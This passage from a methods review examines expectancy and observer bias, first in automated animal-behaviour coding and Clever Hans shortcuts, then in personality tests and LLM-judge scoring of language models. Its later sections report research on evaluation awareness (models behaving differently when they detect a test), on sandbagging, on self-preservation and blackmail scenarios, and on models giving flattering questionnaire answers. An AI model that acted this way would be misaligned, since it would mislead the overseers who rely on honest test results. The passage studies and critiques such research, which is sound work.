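| Labels by five other people, after training on six videos from each | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Seven new behaviours, some very rare, with few examples | 0.34 | 0.32, or 0.36 with adjusted thresholds |

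The best entry in the second task also learned how similar the annotators were, and it separated two of the five from the other three. All five worked in the same laboratory, so the data don't measure differences between laboratories, which are probably larger.

Tjandrasuwita, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to make such personal definitions explicit in *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior*. They took ten mouse videos that nine experts had labelled and searched for a short formula that would reproduce each expert's labels. Each formula uses only a few measurements, such as speed or the distance between the mice, and shows how much weight each measurement gets in the seconds before and after a frame. Two annotators can then compare formulas and argue about the definition, which is difficult when they know only which frames they labelled differently.

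### How expectations return

Labellers who know which group each animal is in can pass their expectations on to a classifier. In the earlier invented experiment, coders produced a false difference by calling ambiguous shoves aggressive only in mice that had received the drug. A classifier trained on their labels but given only body positions can't distinguish a treated mouse's shove from a control's, so it labels them alike and the false difference disappears. But if only the treated mice wear a cable and the classifier is given the full image, it can learn to label ambiguous shoves aggressive when the mouse has a cable. It will then reproduce the coders' bias in new videos.

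*The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (Braszczok, Brookes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of videos for recognising social behaviour in wild apes filmed by automatic cameras. The team narrowed a large collection to about 2,000 candidate videos, then picked 100 that showed clear, sustained interactions. These are good examples for training a program, but a program tested on them may do worse on ordinary footage, where leaves often half hide an ape.

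Researchers can also choose a program after seeing its results. A classifier usually gives each frame a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as an attack. In the third CalMS21 task, adjusting these thresholds was enough to move the best entry's F1 from below the basic program's to above it. Suppose a team tries five settings and keeps whichever gives the clearest difference between its groups. If the drug does nothing and the five results are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

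1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

instead of 0.05. In practice the settings will give similar results, so the true figure will be lower, but it will still be above 0.05. To avoid this, the team can fix the program and threshold using separate labelled videos before comparing the groups.

Manual corrections carry a similar risk. In the ape dataset, one annotator reviewed all the boxes that a program had drawn and removed duplicates and mistaken identities, which is good practice if the reviewer looks at everything. A researcher who checks only the surprising results will correct errors that count against the hypothesis and miss those that favour it. The person making corrections should be blind to the groups and check either every video or a random sample.

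### How close programs come to people

Segalin and colleagues tested how well MARS agreed with the person who had labelled its training videos. It did about as well as other trained annotators for attack and close investigation, and slightly worse for mounting. It did better against the combined judgement of six annotators, particularly for attack. That comparison slightly favoured MARS, because the six included the person it had learned from, while the team compared each human annotator with only the other five.

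"Human-level" means that MARS's labels agree with those of members of one laboratory about as well as the members' labels agree with one another. If the members share a mistaken idea of what an attack looks like, MARS's labels will reflect it. Errors near the start and end of a bout, where the CalMS21 programs made many of theirs, may matter less to a study of total fighting time than to one that counts fights.

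### The Clever Hans effect in machines

A classifier may learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with the correct label. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, traces the name "Clever Hans effect" to the horse.

The best-known machine example also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two programs that recognised objects in photographs, both with excellent test scores. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to the answer, showed that one program was relying on this tag. When the researchers cut it out, the program could no longer recognise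 the horse, and when they pasted it on to a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The test scores did not reveal the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

The background of a video can act in the same way. Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025), in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, collected 5,070 clips of wild chimpanzees from 389 camera locations and paired each with a clip from the same camera with no chimpanzee in it. They trained one program on the chimpanzee clips and another on the empty ones, giving each empty clip the labels of its partner, and tested both on new clips of chimpanzees. The scores below are for their strongest type of program. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the program ranks clips that contain a behaviour above clips that don't, averaged over the behaviours.

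| What the program learned from | Tested at the same cameras | Tested at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with chimpanzees | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Empty clips | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| No video, only how common each behaviour is | 14.7 | 14.9 |

A program trained only on clips without chimpanzees reached about 65 per cent of the ordinary program's score. This overstates the background's contribution, because a program given no video at all scores nearly 15. Above that baseline, training on the empty clips produced about half of the ordinary program's gain at familiar cameras and 45 per cent at new ones.

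Some use of the background is reasonable. Chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds, so the place is evidence about the behaviour. Using the background becomes a problem when researchers want to know whether chimpanzees behave differently in different places. A program that relies on it could report more feeding near termite mounds because it has learned to associate the mounds with feeding, much as the students judged hens to be happier when they were labelled organic.

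The success with the empty clips proves that the cue was available, but not that the ordinary program used it. The ordinary program's fall from 51.5 to 35.3 at new cameras is better evidence that it relied on familiar places, though new locations also bring different light and angles. Braszczok and colleagues train and test a program on clips in which they have blanked out everything except the apes. A lower score on such clips would show that the surroundings had been helping, though some of that help may be legitimate, since it is hard to recognise climbing without seeing the tree.

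Researchers can reduce the effect once they have found it. Brookes and colleagues had their program subtract its internal description of the empty clip from its description of the chimpanzee clip, which raised the score at new cameras from 35.3 to 39.0. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes another method. The team generates altered pictures that change the classifier's answer, and a person judges whether the relevant feature has changed. If a program that looks for blond hair changes its answer when the alteration turns a woman into a man but leaves the hair blond, it has been using sex as a shortcut. The team adds such pictures to the training data with the correct label and trains the program again. They also cite evidence that very large models trained on varied data take shortcuts too,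 so more data alone does not solve the problem.

The simplest way to detect a shortcut is to remove the behaviour and check whether the program is still accurate. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did this with recordings that researchers use to train programs to detect illness from speech. With one type of program, the F1 score for dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles, was 0.87 on full recordings and 0.90 on the silent parts alone. For depression it was 0.74 on both. For one set of Parkinson's recordings, however, it fell from 0.74 to 0.46 without the speech, as it should if the program had relied on the voice. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, of whom the test used about three, so its exact figures mean little. A shelter could check a program that scores friendliness by running it on film taken before the stranger entered the room. If the program still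 separated the friendly dogs from the others, it would be using something other than how they greeted the stranger, such as their kennel or their size.

### What a camera can't correct

Automated tracking, like blind coding, does not prevent cueing. If a detection dog sits because its handler has slowed down beside a piece of red paper, a tracking program will correctly record that the dog sat.

Automated tracking can help researchers look for cueing if they track the handler as well as the dog. They could measure whether the handler slows down, turns or reaches for a treat before the dog gives its signal. But the handler might be responding to the dog, and a camera may miss a change in breathing or a tug on the lead. To show that the handler caused the signal, researchers would still have to vary what the handler knows.

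### General models as coders in 2025 and 2026

Most of the programs described so far need training for each new task. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, might need only a written description of the behaviour. In *Preliminary Use of Vision Language Model Driven Extraction of Mouse Behavior*, Goulart, Shuler and colleagues (2025) built one to track several behaviours of mice over time in a study of fear. They report high accuracy with little human input.

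*Rodent-Bench* (Heap, Casado Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of three commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. Each had to divide rodent videos into labelled periods of behaviours such as grooming, scratching, freezing and attack. None did well enough to be useful as an assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its scores were highest on grooming, moderate on the CalMS21 social behaviours, and close to chance on freezing and on one set of scratching videos. Qwen-VL-Max did no better than chance overall and sometimes stopped partway through its answer.

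A program that other researchers had trained to detect scratching found 97.6 per cent of the scratching in videos not used to train it, and 96.9 per cent of what it labelled as scratching was correct. On that task, at least, the specialised program was far ahead. The comparison with people is less direct, because Heap and colleagues did not have human annotators label the same videos again. On attack, mounting and investigation, however, MARS had roughly matched trained annotators, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only moderate scores on similar footage.

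Part of the failure may have come from the test. The models had to give times in whole minutes and seconds, although some of the freezing lasted less than a second. Definitions also varied within the benchmark. One prompt counted scratching with the hind legs as grooming, while another dataset had separate labels for the two. Heap and colleagues did little to refine the prompts, and the models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models can do.

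*BehaviorVLM* (Ke, 2026) groups similar clips, uses a general vision-language model to describe each clip, and then uses a general language model to merge and name the groups. It also flags body-part labels that don't fit together geometrically, so that people can check them. Automating the naming saves labour in unsupervised analysis, but because the models learned from human descriptions, the names may repeat common assumptions about what a mouse is doing.

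Vision-language models can also take in an expectation directly. A researcher can type into the instructions that a hen is organic, or leave a cage card with that information visible in the video, whereas MARS has no input for it. To measure the effect, researchers could give a model the same clips with true and false descriptions, as Tuyttens and colleagues did with veterinary students.

The low cost of automated coding makes the choice of settings harder to police. Heap and colleagues spent about $7 on Gemini 2.5 Pro for their whole benchmark, whose full-length version contains about 21 hours of video. Coding by hand takes three to four times the length of the video, so a person would need at least 60 hours. With runs this inexpensive, a laboratory can try a dozen prompts and keep the one that produces the expected difference. The laboratory should therefore choose the prompt by its agreement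 with blind human coders on separate clips, before anyone compares the groups.

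## Prompts as cues in personality tests of language models

When a model scores a video of hens, a prompt that says which hens are organic can bias its scores. When researchers test the model's own personality, the model is the subject rather than the coder, and any expectation in the prompt's wording acts as a cue. Hans could watch a questioner's head, and a detection dog can feel a tug on its lead. A model taking a written test has only the text, so researchers can easily record its cues but cannot remove them.

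### How a model takes a personality test

Many of these tests reuse questionnaires written for people. The most familiar ones measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious or easily upset). The researcher may begin with a system prompt, text that sets the model's role before the conversation starts, such as an instruction to answer as an elderly person. The researcher then gives the model an item, such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", and a rating scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model replies with a number.

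Researchers average the answers to all the items on one trait, after reversing the scores of items worded in the opposite direction. If a model gives 5, 4 and 5 to three agreeable statements and 2 to a disagreeable one, the 2 counts as 6 − 2 = 4, and the agreeableness score is 4.5.

The prompt can be very short. For Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, each request contained a single item with its instructions and scale, and asked for one whole number. They call this prompt neutral, but its first sentence tells the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire. Several parts of an ordinary prompt can point towards an answer:

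| Part of the prompt | What a model could infer from it |
|---|---|
| Mention of a questionnaire or study | This is a test |
| System prompt or assigned character | The answers should fit this character |
| Trait words in the item, such as "forgiving" | Which trait the item measures |
| Other items in the same prompt | Which traits the whole test covers |
| Order and labels of the scale | Which answers are usual |
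| "Answer honestly" or "make a good impression" | What kind of answer the researcher wants |

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found in *Model Hypnosis* that rewording an unrelated story could change a model's answer about whether it was conscious.

Some of these cues come from a researcher's expectation. Someone who thinks a model is anxious may ask how often it worries about its mistakes, while a colleague would ask how calmly it corrects them. Other cues work whatever the researcher expects. Psychologists call it socially desirable responding when people give the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one, as when job applicants call themselves punctual. Developers train most models to be helpful and inoffensive, so a model may have learned to favour the pleasant answer, much as Hans learned to stop tapping for a treat. Strictly, a skewed answer is an expectancy effect only when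 the researcher's own prediction shaped the wording, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

### Looking good on a questionnaire

According to *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave Big Five questionnaires to several families of models and found that scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait once the models could infer that someone was evaluating them. The desirable end is the high end for every trait except neuroticism.

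To measure how far scores can move, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They generated descriptions of 50 invented people with known Big Five scores, and every model answered as each of these people. It did so once with an instruction to be as honest as possible and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The size of the shift for each trait is

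*d* = average shift across the 50 people ÷ standard deviation of those shifts

When the nine models rated 60 statements one at a time, every model's scores on all five traits shifted in the desirable direction, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model used a seven-point scale to indicate which was more accurate. With this format, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

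The pairs work for the same reason that a coder's fondness for all shelter dogs did no harm to the comparison between sprayed and unsprayed ones. Suppose that the wish to look good adds an amount *b* to the appeal of any statement that is equally flattering. For a left-hand statement with appeal *L* and a right-hand one with appeal *R*, the answer depends on

(*R* + *b*) − (*L* + *b*) = *R* − *L*

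and *b* disappears. This works only if the statements really are equally flattering. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate desirability on a nine-point scale, and no pair differed by more than 0.18. Both models were also among the nine under test, but the team checked the ratings against established human ones.

The count of four out of 45 slightly overstates how well the pairs work, because with 50 invented people and a correction for running so many tests, a shift has to reach a *d* of about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as a reason for caution, and some models still shifted noticeably. Scores from the pairs also matched the invented people's true profiles less closely than ordinary ratings did, although most correlations stayed at 0.5 or above. This may be partly because the pairs collected 30 answers instead of 60. The team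 recommends ordinary ratings when nothing in the setting rewards a good impression, and pairs when the test is an audit.

The instruction to make a good impression is also an explicit request, like the directions that the Vienna owners gave their dogs when the researchers allowed it. The nine models' shifts are therefore evidence of how far answers on an ordinary rating scale can move towards flattery. They do not measure how flattering the answers are without that instruction, and Salecha and colleagues' result is more relevant to that question.

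### Recognising what an item measures

A model can favour the desirable answer to an item only if something in the text distinguishes that answer. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed seven open models an item with the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score (the measure used earlier for behaviour classifiers) ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on four established questionnaires. It was 0.09 on replies to everyday requests, such as one for advice about inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

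A language model that recognises "forgiving", "kind" and "trusting" as agreeableness items could describe itself as all three without having an agreeable disposition. This matters because researchers often treat such consistency as a sign of a real trait.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting 84 items to make the trait or value less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation in scores explained by an item's trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, where about 9 per cent would be expected by chance. It fell in all eight models they tested. In a questionnaire about values, such as benevolence and power, the share fell from 53 to 43 per cent, which could be due to chance. A rewritten item may also be a worse measure of its trait, which would make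 answers less consistent even if the original gave no cue. However, the rewritten questionnaires agreed better than the originals with the separate measure of behaviour described below.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen the response to the cue. Across four pairs of models before and after this training, the share of variation explained by the value an item measured rose from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items but hardly changed on the rewritten ones. With only four pairs, even a perfectly consistent difference cannot reach the usual threshold for significance, and the Big Five items showed no such consistent pattern.

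Song and colleagues also compared the questionnaires with behaviour, using 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. People had already rated how well each reply matched their own thinking, so researchers could link replies to the values and traits of those who liked them. The team calculated each model's probability of producing each reply, then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the replies linked to them. The table gives the average correlation between rankings across the eight models.

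| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Two questionnaires agree with each other far better than either agrees with the replies. Rankings of only five traits are unstable, and the figures for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. However, the averages show the same pattern for values, where there are ten items to rank.

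It is less clear which measure is at fault. The probability of a reply depends on its length, style and vocabulary as well as the values it expresses. Song and colleagues adjusted for length and still found the gap, but values might affect the probability so little that this method can hardly detect them. People's ratings of the same replies did reflect their questionnaire scores, so the replies contain the relevant information, though their probabilities may not. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence that wording acts as a cue, because it avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same questionnaire.

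### One tendency across 45 questionnaires

If models respond to features that many questionnaires share, their scores on supposedly different traits should rise and fall together. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to conspiracy beliefs. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 47.1 per cent, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if the scores were unrelated.

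They named it the "Pinocchio dimension". To find out what it reflected, they asked three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis to rate 300 items for six qualities, such as how far an item concerned inner life and how desirable agreeing with it would be. Models at the high end tended to agree more with items about feelings and sensations, and less with items that would make them look good. The ratings explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in how closely items followed the dimension.

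A high score on an anxiety questionnaire may therefore mean only that a model is readier than others to claim feelings. Companies differ in how they train models to talk about themselves, but these differences don't determine a model's score on the dimension either. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

The team also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less on many items about experience, as one would expect if they had differed in their willingness to claim experiences for themselves. Unusable answers fell from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent. A score built from the items on which disagreement had shrunk correlated at 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension. However, the score and the dimension both come from the same answers to the neutral prompt, so some correlation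 was to be expected.

### Evaluation awareness

Asking a model to rate how forgiving it is from 1 to 5 is obviously a test. Researchers worry more about tests that imitate ordinary use, because a model might recognise them and behave better than it would with a real user. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to assume, that it is being tested.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of measuring whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation was a test, and in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with accuracy well above chance. More often, a second model searches the first one's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Developers publish the results in the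 system cards that accompany new models, and have recently reported that such remarks have become less frequent from one release to the next.

That decline does not prove that models notice fewer tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two Anthropic models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

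Counting only the spontaneous remarks would suggest that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, but the newer model was more than three times as likely to identify a test when asked. Both models have since had successors, so the figures illustrate a problem with the method more than they describe current systems.

Asking "was that a test?" suggests that it may have been, so a model that answers yes may not have noticed anything at the time. The first row also needs a matching figure for real conversations, because a model that had become quicker to suspect a test in general would score higher on that row too. Researchers have tried to avoid asking by looking for awareness in a model's internal activity, but Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods could not do this reliably.

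Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they detect a test. By directly altering models' reasoning, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) shifted safety-related behaviour by changing a model's awareness of tests, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most on their answers. Models that mention tests more often also tend to score as safer, but this correlation could arise because cautious models do both.

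These results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the task. They also concern safety tests, where the better-looking answer is usually clear. On a trait questionnaire, a model may recognise the test but be unable to tell which answer looks best, for example when an item asks whether it prefers routine.

### Varying a cue that cannot be removed

Pfungst could test Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. Blinding the person who submits a prompt to a language model achieves almost nothing, because the wording already reflects what its author expected. Instead, the prompts have to be written by someone who does not know which result the team predicts. Even then, each item reveals something about what it measures, so researchers have to vary the remaining cues and check whether the score changes with them.

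The most direct method is to write opposed wordings. Suppose that a team believes a model is agreeable. It asks the same items after a sentence implying that most assistants are warm, after one implying that most are blunt, and with neither. With invented figures, the agreeableness scores on a five-point scale might be 4.6, 3.8 and 4.4. The gap of 0.8 between the two opposed wordings shows that the score is sensitive to cues. Their average, 4.2, would equal the uncued score only if both sentences pushed equally hard:

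average = uncued score + (upward push − downward push) ÷ 2

The plain version is no safer as an estimate, because its wording may also influence the answers. The team should report the range as well as any single figure. Okada and colleagues' two instructions cover half of this design, and adding an instruction to make a bad impression would complete it.

Opposed wordings test only the cues that someone has thought of. A paraphrase set also catches unintended ones. The team writes, say, ten versions of each prompt with the same meaning and gives them all to each model. Suppose that two models differ by 0.3 points on average, and that each model's score varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two models respond to the paraphrases independently, the standard error of the difference is

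√2 × 0.4 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.18

so the gap is less than two standard errors and may be due to the choice of words. A team that asked only one version, however often, could not see this uncertainty. The paraphrases should come from several people. If one author writes all ten, they may share an assumption, as coders with the same teacher can share a mistake.

A control prompt keeps the form of the test but removes the trait. Plisiecki and colleagues included a questionnaire called Gavagai, taken from a paper titled *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, but pooled its scores with the rest. Scored separately, such a questionnaire would show how much consistency comes from a model's habits with rating scales, such as always choosing the middle. If a model answers it as consistently as it answers a real one, consistency is weak evidence about the model's character. Researchers can also reverse the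 scale, as Song and colleagues did, and average the scores from the two orders.

None of this helps if the team tries twenty prompts and publishes the one that produces the clearest personality. The team should settle the wording using one set of models or items before testing the others, as with the settings of a tracking program. Since prompts are text, the team can also publish every version it tried.

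### When a claim needs a control

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute use the history of ape language research to argue for stricter controls in studies of "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. They say both fields rely on striking anecdotes, use too few control conditions, work from vague theories, and attribute human intentions without enough evidence. The chimpanzee Nim's teachers supplied many of his signs themselves, and a prompt may likewise supply the behaviour that a researcher then reports.

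Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models may have been following instructions, as they tend to do. They propose controls that keep the structure of a scenario and change its story. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and report alarm when it pursues the unwelcome one, such as avoiding being shut down. If a model wavers just as often when it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, the wavering may have nothing to do with self-preservation.

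They also question the phrase "evaluation awareness", because sorting transcripts into tests and real conversations only shows that a model can tell two kinds of text apart. They compare this with a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, which nobody would credit with knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is fair for studies that only ask models to sort transcripts, but weaker for experiments in which changing a model's reasoning about tests also changes what it does.

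Their account of the ape researchers is harsher than the record supports. They describe the researchers as simply watching and noting impressive feats without considering chance, but the Gardners had tested Washoe's vocabulary with pictures that neither of her observers could see. Some of the early work controlled well for narrow claims about words but poorly for broad claims about language.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of the complaint, but argued that the need for controls depends on the purpose of a test:

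| What the researchers want to know | How much a control matters |
|---|---|
| How likely the model is to do something in practice | Essential, because an instruction can produce almost any behaviour |
| Whether it could do it at all | Varies; one example may be enough if luck could not explain it |
| Whether a claim that it never does it is false | Least, because a single counterexample refutes the claim |

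On this view, the blackmail scenario that Summerfield and colleagues criticise as contrived belongs in the last row, since its designers were looking for failures and had said so. This is a good defence of the experiment, provided that nobody cites it as an estimate of how often models blackmail people. The defence doesn't apply to personality tests. A trait is a tendency, so every trait score is a claim of the first kind and needs the strictest controls.

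### Context as part of a model's character

So far, every change of score with the prompt has been treated as a distortion. In interactionist theories of human personality, however, behaviour depends on a person's dispositions and situation together, and how someone changes between situations is part of their personality. On this view, the difference between how talkative someone is at parties and at funerals is not a measurement error.

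Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to models in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. They generated 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in each of two languages, English and Japanese. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. The prompt told it to be emotional, rational or neither, and either specified a high level of one Big Five trait or left personality open. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the traits GPT-5.2 expressed. The table gives the share of the variation in English scores that each part of the prompt explained. Combinations of these parts and chance explain the rest.

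| Expressed trait | Instruction to have the trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling the model to be rational or emotional affected its apparent conscientiousness far more than telling it to be conscientious. Even when the prompt specified no trait, the model seemed more conscientious and less open as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner. Neuroticism looks stable across contexts partly because of the scale's upper limit. In ordinary chat, the model told to be neurotic got the maximum score in every style, so an emotional style could not raise it.

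The percentages also depend on which instructions the researchers chose, since a stronger description of a role would account for a larger share. Because only one model produced the dialogues, the study can't show whether these responses distinguish GPT-5.2 from other models. It shows that context affects the impression a model gives, which the interactionist view requires, but this isn't enough to establish that the response is a trait.

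Summerfield and colleagues suggest a reason for doubt by comparing a model with an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor. But most users meet the same default character, the helpful assistant, so its behaviour in different situations is worth measuring whether or not there is anything behind the character.

A model's response to context would have to be stable to count as part of its character. The change in a model's trait score when it takes on a role is the equivalent of a dog's responsiveness to signals. Researchers could write twenty variants of the salesperson prompt, divide them at random into two sets, and measure the change in conscientiousness for several models with each set. If the models that change most with one set also change most with the other, the response is a property of the models and not of the phrasing. The models should also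 rank in the same order when researchers repeat the test later on the same model versions. The comparison of English and Japanese is a partial check of this kind for one model. The overall patterns were similar, although the average scores for matching conditions typically differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

The change should also follow features of the situation that could reasonably matter. As with Hans, whether a cue's effect is an artefact depends on the claim being tested. An experiment on whether a model becomes more careful when it has a customer to serve has to include that role. But if a model's answers about itself change because someone has paraphrased a story about a walk in the woods, the change is an artefact on either view of personality.

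## Scoring language model text without knowing its source

A numerical answer to a questionnaire needs no interpretation, but when a model answers in its own words, someone must judge how warm or anxious the text is. That person may already have an opinion about the model, which can lead to scoring bias that varying the prompts does not prevent.

### Why researchers score text as well as questionnaires

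Song's team found that a model's questionnaire scores can match its everyday replies poorly, and users see only the replies. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote a Big Five questionnaire as short scenarios in *PERSONA*, a study of ways to control a model's personality. The model responded to each scenario in its own words, and a second model, known as an LLM (large language model) judge, rated the response from 1 to 5.

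Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, compared three ways of measuring the same personalities. They had models play 75 well-known fictional characters and public figures, then checked the scores against personality ratings by users of a fan website.

| What the model did | Who or what scored it | Average correlation with the website's ratings |
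|---|---|---|
| Rated itself on 18 statements | Fixed key | 0.62 |
| Chose between courses of action in 30 scenarios | Fixed score for each option | 0.57 |
| Wrote free answers to 18 questions | LLM judge | 0.52 |

The free answers did slightly worse, as we would expect if judging adds error. But the differences are small for a sample of 75 characters, and the website's ratings are rough. The scenarios measure something close to behaviour without any judge, because the researchers fixed each option's score when they wrote it. However, the model can see all the options, so it may recognise which one looks best. Free text avoids that cue and is closest to what users see.

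Free text can still contain cues from the prompt. The self-ratings correlated at 0.92 with the other two measures when the character's description stated its traits outright, and at 0.74 when the model had only samples of the character's speech. A description that names the traits affects every format in the same way, so agreement between formats partly reflects the description.

Researchers use LLM judges mainly because reading takes people so long. Nagao and colleagues generated 2,160 dialogues, which would take one person 108 hours to read at three minutes each. With an LLM judge, a researcher writes one prompt containing the instructions, the scale and a space for the text, and the judge returns a score, usually with a short reason. Human raters get much the same instructions on a form.

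### When people think they know which model they are using

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how far expectations affect people's ratings. Each of 162 people used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before using it, they read a page giving its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, but described a better model from the same company for another third and a weaker one for the rest. They then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

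Before using the model, people misled into expecting a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those misled into expecting a weaker one rated it at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. People with accurate information gave 5.33. These ratings measure expectation, since nobody had yet seen the model do anything. After using it, both misled groups moved towards a more realistic view, but the gap between them did not fully close.

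GPT-5 scored each finished piece from 1 to 5. Scores rose with the model's true ability but showed no detectable effect of the label, though the label may still have had one. The regression estimate, controlling for the true model, is that people who expected a better model produced work about 0.28 standard deviations better than people who expected a weaker one. The margin of uncertainty runs from about 0.2 in the other direction to 0.8, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the original gap in impressions.

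Like the students who both trained and scored their rats, these participants could influence the result both by how they prompted the model and by how they rated it. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model gave it shorter instructions and submitted text closer to the model's own wording. People who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and worked with it more as a partner. Because the two groups prompted the model differently, some of the remaining gap in ratings may come from differences in the conversations.

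The evidence for the change in working style depends on another LLM judge, which sorted messages into "collaborative" and "directive". Its agreement with human annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, against 0.51 among the annotators). Morabito and colleagues argue that because the judge was not told which page a person had read, its errors fell equally on all groups and could hide a difference but not create one. That is true only if the errors don't depend on anything that differs between the groups. For example, if the judge tends to label short messages directive, the group that wrote shorter messages will look more directive than it was.

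People's impressions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and the quality of the work did not predict the change. The first result relates two opinions that the same person gave in the same session, so a good mood could raise both. The second depends on GPT-5's scores, which correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Scores this noisy would predict little even if people had noticed the quality.

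Participants rated how intelligent, competent and useful the model was, so the study does not show that a label such as "the anxious model" would change ratings of anxiety. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. All the ratings came from a single session. The researchers did not correct their *p*-values for the number of tests. The first gap in perceived intelligence (*p* = 0.0009) would remain significant after a standard correction for about 50 tests, but the matching gap in expected usefulness and ease of use (*p* = 0.029) would not after a correction for two.

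Morabito and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which people gave lower ratings to text labelled as AI-written, whatever its quality.

### What a label might do to an LLM judge

There is less evidence about LLM judges. Morabito and colleagues say it is still unclear whether naming the model behind a text shifts an LLM judge's scores the way their page shifted people's scores. They also cite Yiteng Sun and colleagues, who reported at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction that expectation cues bias the judgements of both people and language models. This finding makes an effect on trait scores likely but doesn't indicate its size.

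A label can easily get into a judge's prompt. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach" as two poetry experts, one introverted and one extroverted. They then asked Google's Gemini to class each answer as introverted or extroverted, and told it that the answers came from a "Poetry Specialist conversation".

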